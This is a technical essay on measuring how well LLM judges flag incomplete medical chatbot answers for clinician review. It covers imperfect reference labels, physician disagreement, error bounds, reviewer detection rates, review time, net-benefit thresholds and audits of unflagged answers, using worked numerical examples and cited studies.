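Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are truly incomplete, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 40%. It flags 270 incomplete answers and 280 complete ones, so W is 55%. The clinicians who provide the reference standard overlook 15% of the incomplete answers, so they label only 255 as incomplete. A study using these labels can measure only the judge's apparent sensitivity, which is the share of those 255 answers that it flags.

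If the clinicians' misses are independent of the judge's, the judge also flags 90% of the 255, and its apparent sensitivity is correct. But its apparent false-positive rate rises from 40% to 43%, because the 45 overlooked answers are labeled complete and the judge's correct flags on them are counted as false alarms.

Now suppose the judge and the clinicians tend to miss the same omissions. The judge misses 30 incomplete answers, all among the 45 that the clinicians overlooked. It flags every answer they labelled incomplete, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%.

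Clinicians can also mark an answer incomplete because of an omission that doesn't matter. Suppose their misses are again unrelated to the judge's, but they wrongly label 10% of the complete answers (70) as incomplete. The judge flags only 40% of these, or 28, so its apparent sensitivity is (229.5 + 28) / 325, or 79%.

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive a general formula that covers all three cases. Write r for the share of incomplete answers that the reference standard labels as incomplete, and g for the share of complete answers that it wrongly labels that way. Then

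apparent Se = [π × Se × r + (1 − π) × f × g + c] / [π × r + (1 − π) × g].

The term c is the extra share of answers that both the judge and the reference standard label incomplete because their errors coincide. It is zero when the errors are independent and 0.0255 in the example with shared blind spots.

At the original threshold, W is 55% in every case. But a service that trusted its labels would move the threshold until the apparent sensitivity was 90%. The next table shows the result if the judge's scores follow two bell curves of equal width. In the second row, the clinicians overlook exactly the 15% of incomplete answers that the judge rates least suspicious.

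| Errors in the labels | Apparent sensitivity at the original threshold | True sensitivity after the reset | W after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of incomplete answers missed, independently of the judge | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| 15% missed, the same ones the judge finds hardest | 100% | 76.5% | 38% |
| 15% missed independently, 10% of complete answers wrongly labelled | 79% | 97% | 74% |

When the labels and the judge share blind spots, the filter appears to need little clinician review. Clinicians read 38% of the answers, but about 70 incomplete ones per thousand go unread instead of 30. False labels make the filter safer than the service realises, but clinicians read many more answers than necessary.

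False labels do more harm when omissions are rare. At 5% prevalence, a reference standard with the same error rates would reduce the judge's apparent sensitivity to 55%, because more than two-thirds of the answers labelled incomplete would really be complete. Resetting the threshold would double W from 43% to 86%.

Even a partial overlap between the judge's errors and the clinicians' can distort the result. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have 96%, because its results correlate at 0.4 with the reference test's results among infected patients. Subtil and colleagues note that such correlation is plausible when two tests work in a similar way or both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. The second condition probably holds for medical answers, since a judge and a busy clinician are both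 more likely to notice a missing emergency warning than a missing rare interaction.

### Labels made by a model

DeLucia and colleagues used HealthBench labels produced by GPT-4.1, which marked each criterion as met or not met in the benchmark's "ideal" answers. The checklist judges did the same task with the same criteria, so DeLucia and colleagues call the judges' inflated AUCs circular.

A model similar to the judges produced the labels by following the same procedure, so the AUC mostly measures how consistently different models apply a checklist. This is close to incorporation bias, although no judge's own verdict was part of the reference standard. The checklist judges' scores also correlated more strongly with one another on HealthBench (0.68 to 0.77) than in any other setting.

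The remaining HealthBench results also depend on GPT-4.1's labels. GPT-5 Mini comes from the same company and might make the same mistakes as GPT-4.1, which would inflate GPT-5 Mini's AUC. Llama did almost as well with the harm rubric (0.65, compared with 0.66), so there is little sign of this. But Li and colleagues warn that when related models agree, we can't tell whether they are evaluating accurately or are ignorant of the same things. Of the 49 health-care studies they reviewed, 27 used only GPT models as judges and 13 involved no human experts.

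There is a reasonable case for using GPT-4.1 to make labels. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared it with physicians on 3,000 HealthBench examples, using the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 against the physicians, who scored 0.68 against one another. DeLucia and colleagues cite 0.79 for GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) found a similar result for Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.70, compared with 0.67 between physicians.

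Two models can agree with physicians equally well and still produce different labels. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade an OpenAI model's answers, the total score was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published score, which used GPT-4.1, and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared three graders on medical answers with deliberately inserted errors. GPT-4.1 was near chance at detecting one type of error, an additional diagnosis, while the other two graders were well above chance. Grader errors like this are systematic, so a larger sample wouldn't average them out.

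Small errors on individual criteria can also change whether an answer passes. Suppose a grader is wrong about one criterion in ten, and an answer truly meets six of its eight criteria, exactly the 75% that DeLucia and colleagues require. The grader then has a 40% chance of scoring it below the cutoff.

### A definition that moves

The 75% cutoff is a choice. With three criteria, an answer must meet all of them to count as complete. With four to seven, it may fail one, and with eight, it may fail two, even if a failed criterion is the emergency warning.

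DeLucia and colleagues define completeness in two ways. The published prevalences of 34% and 77% use the main-text definition, which allows mild omissions on MedExpert and up to a quarter of the criteria to be unmet on HealthBench. A stricter definition in an appendix requires no omissions on MedExpert and every criterion to be met on HealthBench. Using it would raise the prevalence of incomplete answers, so clinicians would have more to read even with a perfect judge.

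It is also odd that 77% of a benchmark's "ideal" answers count as incomplete. The answers may really leave out a lot, the criteria may require more than a safe answer needs, or GPT-4.1 may mark too strictly. In the last two cases, many of the labels are wrong under the harm-based definition, and a judge that correctly passes those answers is marked as wrong. Researchers could show how much this affects W by recalculating it with cutoffs of, say, 50%, 75% and 100%.

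### Physicians who disagree

Using physicians instead of GPT-4.1 would still leave some labels in dispute. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Almost all cases had only two graders, so a majority vote could not resolve most disagreements.

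The 22.5% disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how often a single physician errs. If each physician has the same chance e of being wrong, independently of the other, two physicians disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which puts e at about 13%. The true error rate could be higher, because two physicians who make the same mistake don't disagree. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and random marking at that rate would produce disagreement 35% of the time. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4.

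Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were explained 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to noise in judging individual cases, but it also includes real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't, because their model has no separate term for the case. The disagreement rate suggests that differences between physicians grading the same case account for about 60% of the variation.

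Very little predicted which cases physicians would disagree on. A model using features such as answer length had an AUC of 0.58. The clearest pattern was that physicians disagreed more often when information was missing. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Researchers could get cleaner labels by writing fuller questions, but patients would still send vague ones.

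These figures come from HealthBench's 34 general "consensus" criteria. DeLucia and colleagues discarded those criteria and used ones written for each question, so the figures may not apply directly to the labels they used.

Cancer screening also lacks a perfect reference standard. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed in 75.3% of cases, and in only 48% of those with atypia, a borderline finding. Follow-up can miss a slow-growing tumour, but it relies on the patient's later health rather than another reading of the same image, so its errors are less likely to coincide with the software's. Follow-up would reveal few of the omissions in a chatbot's answers.

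### Reference notes and severity grades

A natural reference standard for an AI-written consultation note is the note a clinician wrote about the same consultation. Fox and colleagues used a model to compare 98 clinician-written notes, from two public collections, with the consultation transcripts. The model found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind.

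The 100% figure reflects the audit as much as the notes. A single model applied a strict standard, and the notes in one collection were brief by design. Even so, the gaps would matter if the notes were used as an answer key, because the comparison can't count an AI scribe's omission of a fact that the clinician also left out.

Other medical benchmarks have similar problems. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated audit flagged 26.6% of 1,047 reference answers to medical calculation problems as likely errors. A physician agreed with the audit in all seven cases they chose to review. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tested an automated evaluator of answers about hospital records. A physician traced 63% of the evaluator's incorrect rejections to mistakes in the reference answers.

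A study that counts only serious omissions also needs reliable severity grades. Fox and colleagues had two models from the same family grade 171 details without written guidance, and the models agreed poorly (kappa 0.18). Of the 52 details that one model graded "supporting", the other graded 37 "critical". The team then wrote a rubric with definitions and examples, and two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 using it.

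That comparison changes the models and the items as well as the instructions, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the rubric. When Fox and colleagues used the rubric in a design closer to the original one, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56. The rubric also made the models stricter. One model family graded 64% of items as critical with the rubric and 51% of the same items without it.

All these kappas measure agreement between models. In two small checks, clinicians gave the same grade as the rubric-guided models for 25 of 32 findings and were never more than one grade away. A harder test used ten facts that the pipeline had graded as critical and flagged as absent. A physician co-author of the study, grading blind, called only one critical at first and six after reviewing the context. A shift of one grade can therefore change which omissions count as positive, which in turn changes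 the prevalence, the sensitivity and W.

### The same verdict for a different reason

A judge can also agree with a correct label by accident. DeLucia and colleagues compared the reasons given for answers that both a judge and the reference standard marked incomplete. The main omission was the same in 24.6% of cases, the reasons overlapped in 45.2%, and they were entirely different in 30.2%. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's reason was that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it didn't list warning signs and conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

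GPT-5 Mini, one of the models under test, made these comparisons with the help of a few examples annotated by two of the authors. The analysis also seems to include the circular checklist results, which DeLucia and colleagues say they excluded. Based on the published sensitivities, there should be about 6,100 shared "incomplete" verdicts without those results and about 8,800 with them, and the analysis covers 8,725. Judges that use the same criteria as the labels should name the same omissions more often, so reasons may match less than 24.6% of the time when judges don't use those criteria.

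How much this matters depends on how clinicians use the flag. If they read the whole answer without relying on the judge's reason, they may still catch the omission when that reason is wrong. If they check only the gap the judge names, effective sensitivity is much lower. With this mix of reasons, a judge that flagged 90% of incomplete answers would name the right omission in only 22% of all incomplete answers, or 63% if partial overlap counts.

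Some false positives may be real omissions that the clinician overlooked. In about 80% of false positives, the judge's concerns were unrelated to anything the clinician had mentioned. DeLucia and colleagues' classifier attributed most false positives to judges requiring inessential detail, but it treated the clinician as correct. A clinician who had not labelled the answer would have to review the judge's concern to determine whether it was a real omission or an inessential detail.

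### Panels, composite standards and second looks

Diagnostic researchers often deal with an uncertain reference standard by asking several experts. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) survey this practice in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. The experts may vote independently or discuss each case until they agree. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that strong personalities can dominate a discussion, and that experts who know the result of the test under evaluation can introduce incorporation bias. Having experts vote independently, without seeing the judge's output, avoids both problems.

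The voting rule makes a large difference when omissions are rare. The next table assumes 5% prevalence, a judge with a true sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 40%, and physicians who each err independently on 13% of answers. The 13% figure comes from the HealthBench calculation.

| Who must call an answer incomplete | Incomplete answers missed | Complete answers wrongly labelled | Judge's apparent sensitivity |
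|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 13% | 13% | 53% |
| At least two of three | 4.6% | 4.6% | 66% |
| Both of two | 24% | 1.7% | 75% |
| All three | 34% | 0.2% | 87% |

The majority vote misses the fewest incomplete answers, but requiring unanimity gives a better estimate of the judge's sensitivity. When incomplete answers are rare, most of the error in that estimate comes from complete answers mislabeled as incomplete, and unanimity reduces these. However, physicians agree unanimously mostly on obvious omissions, which the judge probably finds easier too. Its measured sensitivity could then be too high, and an analysis that assumes independent errors would not reveal this.

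A composite reference standard combines different tests by a fixed rule instead of combining several opinions of the same kind. For medical answers, a pharmacist's check for drug interactions and a clinician's check for emergency warnings could each be enough to label an answer incomplete. An "either" rule like this catches more omissions but also labels more complete answers as incomplete. In the typhoid example, a test with a true sensitivity of 80% appeared to have a sensitivity of only 52.5% when measured against a composite standard, even though all the errors were independent. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, adds that the composite must leave out the test under evaluation to avoid incorporation bias. An AI judge therefore can't help make the labels used to measure its accuracy.

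It would take less work to have a second clinician review only the answers on which the judge and the first clinician disagree. Diagnostic researchers call this discrepant analysis, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts generally advise against it. The review can correct labelling errors that make the judge look worse, but it misses those that make the judge look better. In the example with shared blind spots, the second clinician would never see the 30 incomplete answers that the judge and the first clinician had both passed. In a modified version, the second clinician also reviews a sample of the answers on which the two agreed. Subtil and colleagues found that discrepant analysis can be the least biased method in some scenarios, so its value depends on how the errors arise.

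### Latent class models

Latent class models need no reference standard. They treat the truth as unknown and infer it from the pattern of results across several imperfect tests. Three judges giving yes-or-no verdicts can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate make seven unknowns, so the model can solve for them if the judges' errors are independent once the truth is known, an assumption called conditional independence.

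LLM judges are unlikely to satisfy this assumption. Suppose 15% of incomplete answers omit something that none of three judges can recognize as missing. Each judge flags 40% of these answers, the same rate at which it wrongly flags complete ones, and 90% of the other incomplete answers. A latent class model would fit the verdicts perfectly by treating the answers with unrecognized omissions as complete. It would estimate each judge's sensitivity at 90%, but the true figure is 82.5% (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.40). Because the fit is perfect, more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

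Some versions allow for correlated errors, including one for repeated LLM verdicts in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025). But it is hard to know which form of correlation to assume. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reviews simulations in which different forms gave substantially different accuracy estimates. With ten tests or fewer, researchers could rarely tell from the data which form was right. The paper suggests adding a partial gold standard, in which researchers establish the truth for some cases by a better method. For medical answers, this could mean having a panel carefully review a random subset.

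### Planted omissions

Fox and colleagues created the omissions themselves, so their labels didn't depend on a reviewer noticing what was missing. If a warning is deleted from an answer, nobody has to judge whether it is absent. This removes most false labels, but the researchers then choose which omissions the judge has to find, and these may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. Detection and false-alarm rates changed on real notes, which shows how much this difference can matter.

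Planting also doesn't guarantee that the unedited notes are complete. Of the 98 reference notes that Fox and colleagues repaired to make clean versions, 17 still failed the strictest check. The fact extraction from transcripts seems reliable, since it recovered 646 of 650 facts that the team had listed for consultations they wrote themselves.

The evaluation may also be circular in a subtler way, because the detection pipeline lists facts from a transcript and checks them, the team built the test set the same way, and the same model extracted the facts for both. Fox and colleagues respond that a different fact-checking method, with its own prompts and another model listing the facts, ranked pairs of notes about equally well. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from which. The physician agreed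 with the pipeline on all ten, but was the study's lead author. No outside clinician has labelled the omissions, and Fox and colleagues call this their main unresolved question.

### Correcting the labels, or bounding the error

If a service knows how often its labellers err, it can try to correct for the errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives equations for recovering a judge's true sensitivity and false-positive rate from imperfect human labels. In the earlier example with false labels, these equations correct the apparent sensitivity of 79% to the true 90%. However, the result depends on the assumed error rate. Clinicians in that example wrongly labelled 10% of complete answers. If the service assumed 8%, it would get a sensitivity of 87%, and if it assumed 12%, it would get 93%.

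The equations also require the judge's errors to be independent of the clinicians'. Without that assumption, a service can still calculate limits, an approach that *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) develops for medical tests. The simplest case has no false labels. If the apparent sensitivity is a, the judge catches a share a × r of all incomplete answers among those that the clinicians labelled. Of the remaining 1 − r, it might have caught none or all. Therefore

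a × r ≤ Se ≤ a × r + (1 − r).

If the apparent sensitivity is 90% and clinicians miss 5% of incomplete answers, the true sensitivity is between 85.5% and 90.5%. If they miss 15%, it is between 76.5% and 91.5%. If they miss more than 10%, even a judge that flags every answer they labelled incomplete can't be shown to reach 90% without some assumption about the answers they overlooked. Keeping misses to 10% is demanding, since physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients in the planted-error experiment that Fox and colleagues cite caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions. People asked specifically to look for omissions would probably do better.

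*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a range like this whenever the calibration data don't cover the cases of interest. For a filter, the report should also give a range for W, with the threshold reset for each plausible combination of label errors.

The same reasoning can test whether bad labels explain the poor results for judges of chatbot answers. If label errors are independent of the judge's scores, they pull its AUC towards 0.5:

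apparent AUC − 0.5 = (true AUC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1),

where p is the share of "incomplete" labels that are correct and q is the share of "complete" labels that are correct. Suppose the labels are wrong for 13% of incomplete answers and 13% of complete ones. On MedExpert, p is then 73% and q is 94%. A judge with a true AUC of 0.85 would still have an apparent AUC of 0.73, well above the best published figure of 0.56, which would correspond to a true AUC of only 0.59. Ordinary label error can't explain results that close to chance.

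HealthBench is different because so few of its answers count as complete. At the same error rates, only about half of its "complete" labels would be correct, and the best published AUC of 0.66 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.83. At 5% prevalence, the higher AUC would reduce W from about 76% to 50%. The actual error rate of GPT-4.1's labels is unknown, and if its errors coincide with the judges', the true AUC could be lower than 0.83. Clinicians could check the labels by re-reading the roughly 295 answers that GPT-4.1 marked as complete, along with a sample of the rest.

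## From flagged answers to omissions caught and clinician time

W counts the answers that clinicians open. Even with perfect labels, it doesn't measure whether clinicians notice the omissions or how long they take, and either can change whether a filter is worth running.

### Whether the reviewer finds the omission

In the planted-error experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients. If clinicians find the omission in 30% of the incomplete answers they read, a filter with 90% sensitivity leads them to catch

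0.90 × 0.30 = 27%

of all omissions. Of every 100 incomplete answers, 10 never reach a clinician, and another 63 reach one who doesn't see the problem.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that clinicians are equally likely to notice an omission whether or not the judge flags the answer. If the judge flags every omission that a clinician would notice, the yield is 30%. If a clinician would have noticed all of the 10% that the judge misses, the yield is 20%. The yield is probably nearer 30%, since obvious omissions are easier for both judges and clinicians to catch.

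Even clinicians who read every answer would catch only 30% of the omissions, so the filter loses 3 percentage points if its misses are independent of theirs. (The net false omission rate in mammography is lower than the gross rate for the same reason.) A perfect filter would recover those 3 points, while doubling the clinicians' detection rate would add 27.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates errors in US food-assistance payments, also treats the two rates separately. It first assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. When people reviewed only the flagged cases, lowering either rate to 60% left 17 jurisdictions meeting their target.

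The 30% figure comes from one experiment, and rates are higher on other tasks. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists caught 42% to 92% of missing words in reports, but a missing word is easier to spot because the sentence often reads wrongly without it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer can find an omission in an AI-drafted document only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do. A clinician with two minutes per answer is unlikely to do that.

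### Telling the reviewer what may be missing

A flag that shows what may be missing gives the clinician something specific to check. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI-written summaries of consultations and hospital stays. Three clinicians, all co-authors, completed 75 reviews with the source text in front of them. In about half of the reviews, software highlighted source sentences that the summary had probably left out.

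The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without highlights and 60.3% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study's headline figure of 79.0% is higher because it also counts omissions that the software highlighted but the clinician did not mark.

The published figures also allow a rough test of whether the highlights narrowed the clinicians' attention. The software highlighted 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found a further 22.3% by themselves. They marked about two-thirds of the highlighted omissions (38.0 of 56.7 percentage points) and about half of the others (22.3 of 43.3). They also found about half of the omissions when they had no help, so there is no sign that the highlights stopped them looking elsewhere. But the extra detection may not have improved the final text. When a model re-labelled 70 of the edited summaries, the omission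 rate had fallen by about 12 points whether or not the clinician had seen highlights.

A wrong AI suggestion can make clinicians less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside what they believed was an AI's rating. When that rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

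Naming the gap therefore helps only if the judge names the right one often enough. Suppose a correct suggestion raises detection from 30% to 60% and a wrong one lowers it to 15%. Then more than a third of the suggestions must be correct. The judges that DeLucia and colleagues tested might not reach that level, because they often flagged the right answer for the wrong reason. Fox and colleagues' pipeline probably would, since it flagged 45 real notes with a confirmed omission and named a matching fact in 34 of them, by a rough comparison of wording.

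A service can reduce the risk by showing the suggestion only after the clinician has read the answer. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied software that works this way in Germany. Radiologists first read each mammogram unaided. If they saw nothing suspicious but the software rated the image highly suspicious, an alert marked the region. Among 260,739 women screened with the software, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of the cancers found in the group. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

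### Minutes instead of cases

Halving the number of cases clinicians review can save much less than half of their working time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates the effect of using AI to replace one of the two radiologists who read every screening mammogram in Norway. The number of readings would halve, but reading takes up only 9% of breast-centre radiologists' working time, so the saving would be 4.5%.

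Extra follow-up could cancel even that saving. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading and an hour for assessing a woman who is recalled. Replacing one reader saves a minute per woman, so the saving disappears if one more woman in 60 is recalled, which would raise the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.8%. A filter for medical answers also saves less time than it appears to if clinicians have to rewrite the incomplete answers or contact the patients.

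The cases that remain may also take longer than the ones removed. Hovda and colleagues expect this of high-risk mammograms but did not measure it. Eisemann and colleagues did. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. To allow for this, write t₁ for the average time spent on a flagged case and t₀ for the average time an unflagged case would take. The time-weighted workload is

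W × t₁ / (W × t₁ + (1 − W) × t₀).

In the German study, 40.6% of mammograms read with the software were not tagged as normal. By the formula, these took up 0.406 × 67 / (0.406 × 67 + 0.594 × 39), or 54%, of the reading time. Removing the normal-tagged cases would therefore cut the number of cases by 59% but reading time by only 46%. The radiologists could see the tag and may have read normal-tagged cases faster because of it, so the true gap in difficulty could be smaller than the gap in reading time.

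The invented judge flags 360 of 1,000 answers. If a flagged answer takes three minutes to review and an unflagged one takes two, clinicians spend 1,080 minutes on the flagged answers, compared with 2,360 minutes for all 1,000. The flagged answers are 36% of the total but take 46% of the review time. If clinicians notice 30% of the omissions in the answers they review, they catch 27 omissions in 18 hours by reading only the flagged answers, or 30 in about 39 hours by reading everything.

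These review times are made up, and a service would have to measure its own rather than rely on clinicians' impressions of time saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies, and that measured time savings were inconsistent even though many clinicians felt less burdened. Naming the suspected omission may not save time either, since reviews in Bedi and colleagues' study took 11.3 minutes with highlights and 11.4 without.

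### When a review is worth its cost

Let V be the value of catching an omission, C the cost of one review, and d the share of incomplete answers in which the reviewer finds the omission. Reviewing a flagged answer pays when

precision × d × V > C.

The invented judge has a precision of 25%. With d at 30%, a review is worthwhile on average if catching an omission is worth more than about 13 reviews.

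An average over all flagged answers can hide wasteful reviews near the threshold, where the flagged answers look least suspicious. To choose a threshold, a service should apply the rule to the next group of answers it would flag. With the wide judge described earlier, at 90% sensitivity and 5% prevalence, clinicians would read about 85 more answers to reach one more omission. They would notice it 30% of the time, so each additional catch would take about 283 reviews, compared with about 66 for the narrow judge.

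The table assumes that the service considers one caught omission worth 100 reviews. It compares thresholds fixed at 90% sensitivity with thresholds that maximise the total value of caught omissions minus the number of reviews.

| Policy, per 1,000 answers | Sensitivity | Answers read | Omissions caught by clinicians | Value minus cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 100% | 1,000 | 15.0 | 500 |
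| Wide judge, fixed sensitivity | 90% | 612 | 13.5 | 738 |
| Wide judge, best threshold | 75% | 190 | 11.2 | 930 |
| Narrow judge, fixed sensitivity | 90% | 332 | 13.5 | 1,018 |
| Narrow judge, best threshold | 94% | 379 | 14.1 | 1,029 |

A required sensitivity of 90% is much too high for the wide judge and slightly too low for the narrow one. Lowering it to 75% for the wide judge cuts the reading by more than two-thirds, and reviewers catch about two fewer omissions per thousand answers. The choice also depends on the reviewers, who would have to notice 85% of the omissions in flagged answers before 90% sensitivity justified the extra reading with the wide judge.

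### Fixed sensitivity or net benefit

Statisticians usually express this calculation as net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p).

TP and FP count the true and false positives among N cases. The threshold probability, p, is the chance of a problem at which a decision-maker would be indifferent between acting and not acting. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, which applies the measure to AI mammography screening, traces the formula to Peirce in 1884. For a filter, p is C / (d × V). In the example above it is 1/30, so one flagged omission offsets 29 false alarms. Net benefit and value minus cost rank thresholds in the same order.

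Decision curve analysis, developed by Vickers and Elkin, plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, so people who disagree about how much a missed omission matters can each find the net benefit at their own threshold. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses a range from 0.05, where a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, to 0.30, where it counts 2.3 times as much. The plot also shows the net benefit of acting on every case and of acting on none. A filter is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than both at the relevant threshold probability.

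Those comparisons are the main argument for net benefit. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* points out that a given recall doesn't show that a model leads to better outcomes than testing everybody or nobody. *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*, an eye disease study, notes that it is unclear what sensitivity and specificity a test needs before doctors should use it. The table above illustrates Van Calster and colleagues' objection to fixed sensitivities.

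The first reason to fix sensitivity is that it is hard to put a value on an omission. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a radiotherapy study, uses net benefit but states that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Unless the service sets separate values by severity, V also gives a missing emergency warning the same value as any other omission.

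Choosing a threshold by net benefit also makes a patient's protection depend on other patients' answers. If prevalence fell from 5% to 1% and nothing else changed, the narrow judge's sensitivity at its best threshold would drop from 94% to 58%, because clinicians would have to read more to find each omission. This uses their time efficiently, but a patient whose answer lacks a vital warning would be much less likely to have that answer flagged, only because the chatbot makes fewer omissions in other patients' answers.

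A service can also promise and test a maximum miss rate. Bedi and colleagues first set this limit according to how much risk the setting can tolerate, then look for the policy that leaves clinicians the least to read. They suggest a stricter limit where missed content has serious consequences, as in medication plans for patients leaving hospital. In their main test, they allowed an average of 15% of each document's omissions to go unhighlighted. Clinicians would have had to check 29% of the source sentences for short consultations, but 62% to 72% for longer documents.

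A service can combine the two approaches by fixing a sensitivity and then calculating how much clinician time each additional omission caught at that sensitivity takes with the judge in use. At three minutes a review, the last omissions caught at 90% sensitivity take about 14 hours each with the wide judge and a little over 3 hours each with the narrow one. A manager who can't put a general value on catching an omission may still be able to decide whether 14 hours is too much.

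### Auditing the answers nobody reads

The only running check on a filter's misses is a random sample of unflagged answers, and it has to be large because misses are rare. With the narrow judge at 90% sensitivity and 5% prevalence, 668 of every 1,000 answers go unflagged and 5 of those are incomplete, a miss rate of 0.75%. To estimate a miss rate m to within half its value, with 95% confidence, the service needs about

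n = (1.96 / 0.5)² × (1 − m) / m

answers, or roughly 2,000 here. For the lower of the two thresholds studied in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, where 0.12% of the ruled-out mammograms showed cancer, the same precision would take about 12,900.

A smaller sample can still detect a serious failure. If the service audits 400 unflagged answers a month, it should expect to find about three incomplete ones, or about nine if the judge's sensitivity fell to 70% with no change in its false-positive rate. An alarm set at seven or more incomplete answers would go off in about 3% of months when sensitivity had not fallen, and in nearly 80% of months when it had. At 10,000 answers a month, the audit would raise the workload from 33% to 37% of answers.

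This calculation assumes that the auditors find every omission. If they find only 30%, the measured miss rate falls to about 0.22% and the filter looks far safer than it is. The sensitivity estimate is more robust because it compares omissions found among flagged answers with those found among unflagged ones, so a detection rate that is the same in both groups cancels out. But the rates may differ. If clinicians find 60% of the omissions in flagged answers, where the judge's output can guide their search, and 30% in the audit sample, a true sensitivity of 90% appears to be 95%.

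Knowing that an answer has passed the filter could also make an auditor less careful. In Eisemann and colleagues' study, radiologists found cancer in 1.3 of every 10,000 normal-tagged examinations when at least one of them used the software that displayed the tag, and in 2.3 of every 10,000 when neither did. The counts are small (20 and 25 cancers), and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the tag may not explain the difference. A service can guard against this with little effort by mixing the audit sample into the flagged answers and hiding the judge's verdicts and suggestions until the clinician has finished a first reading.
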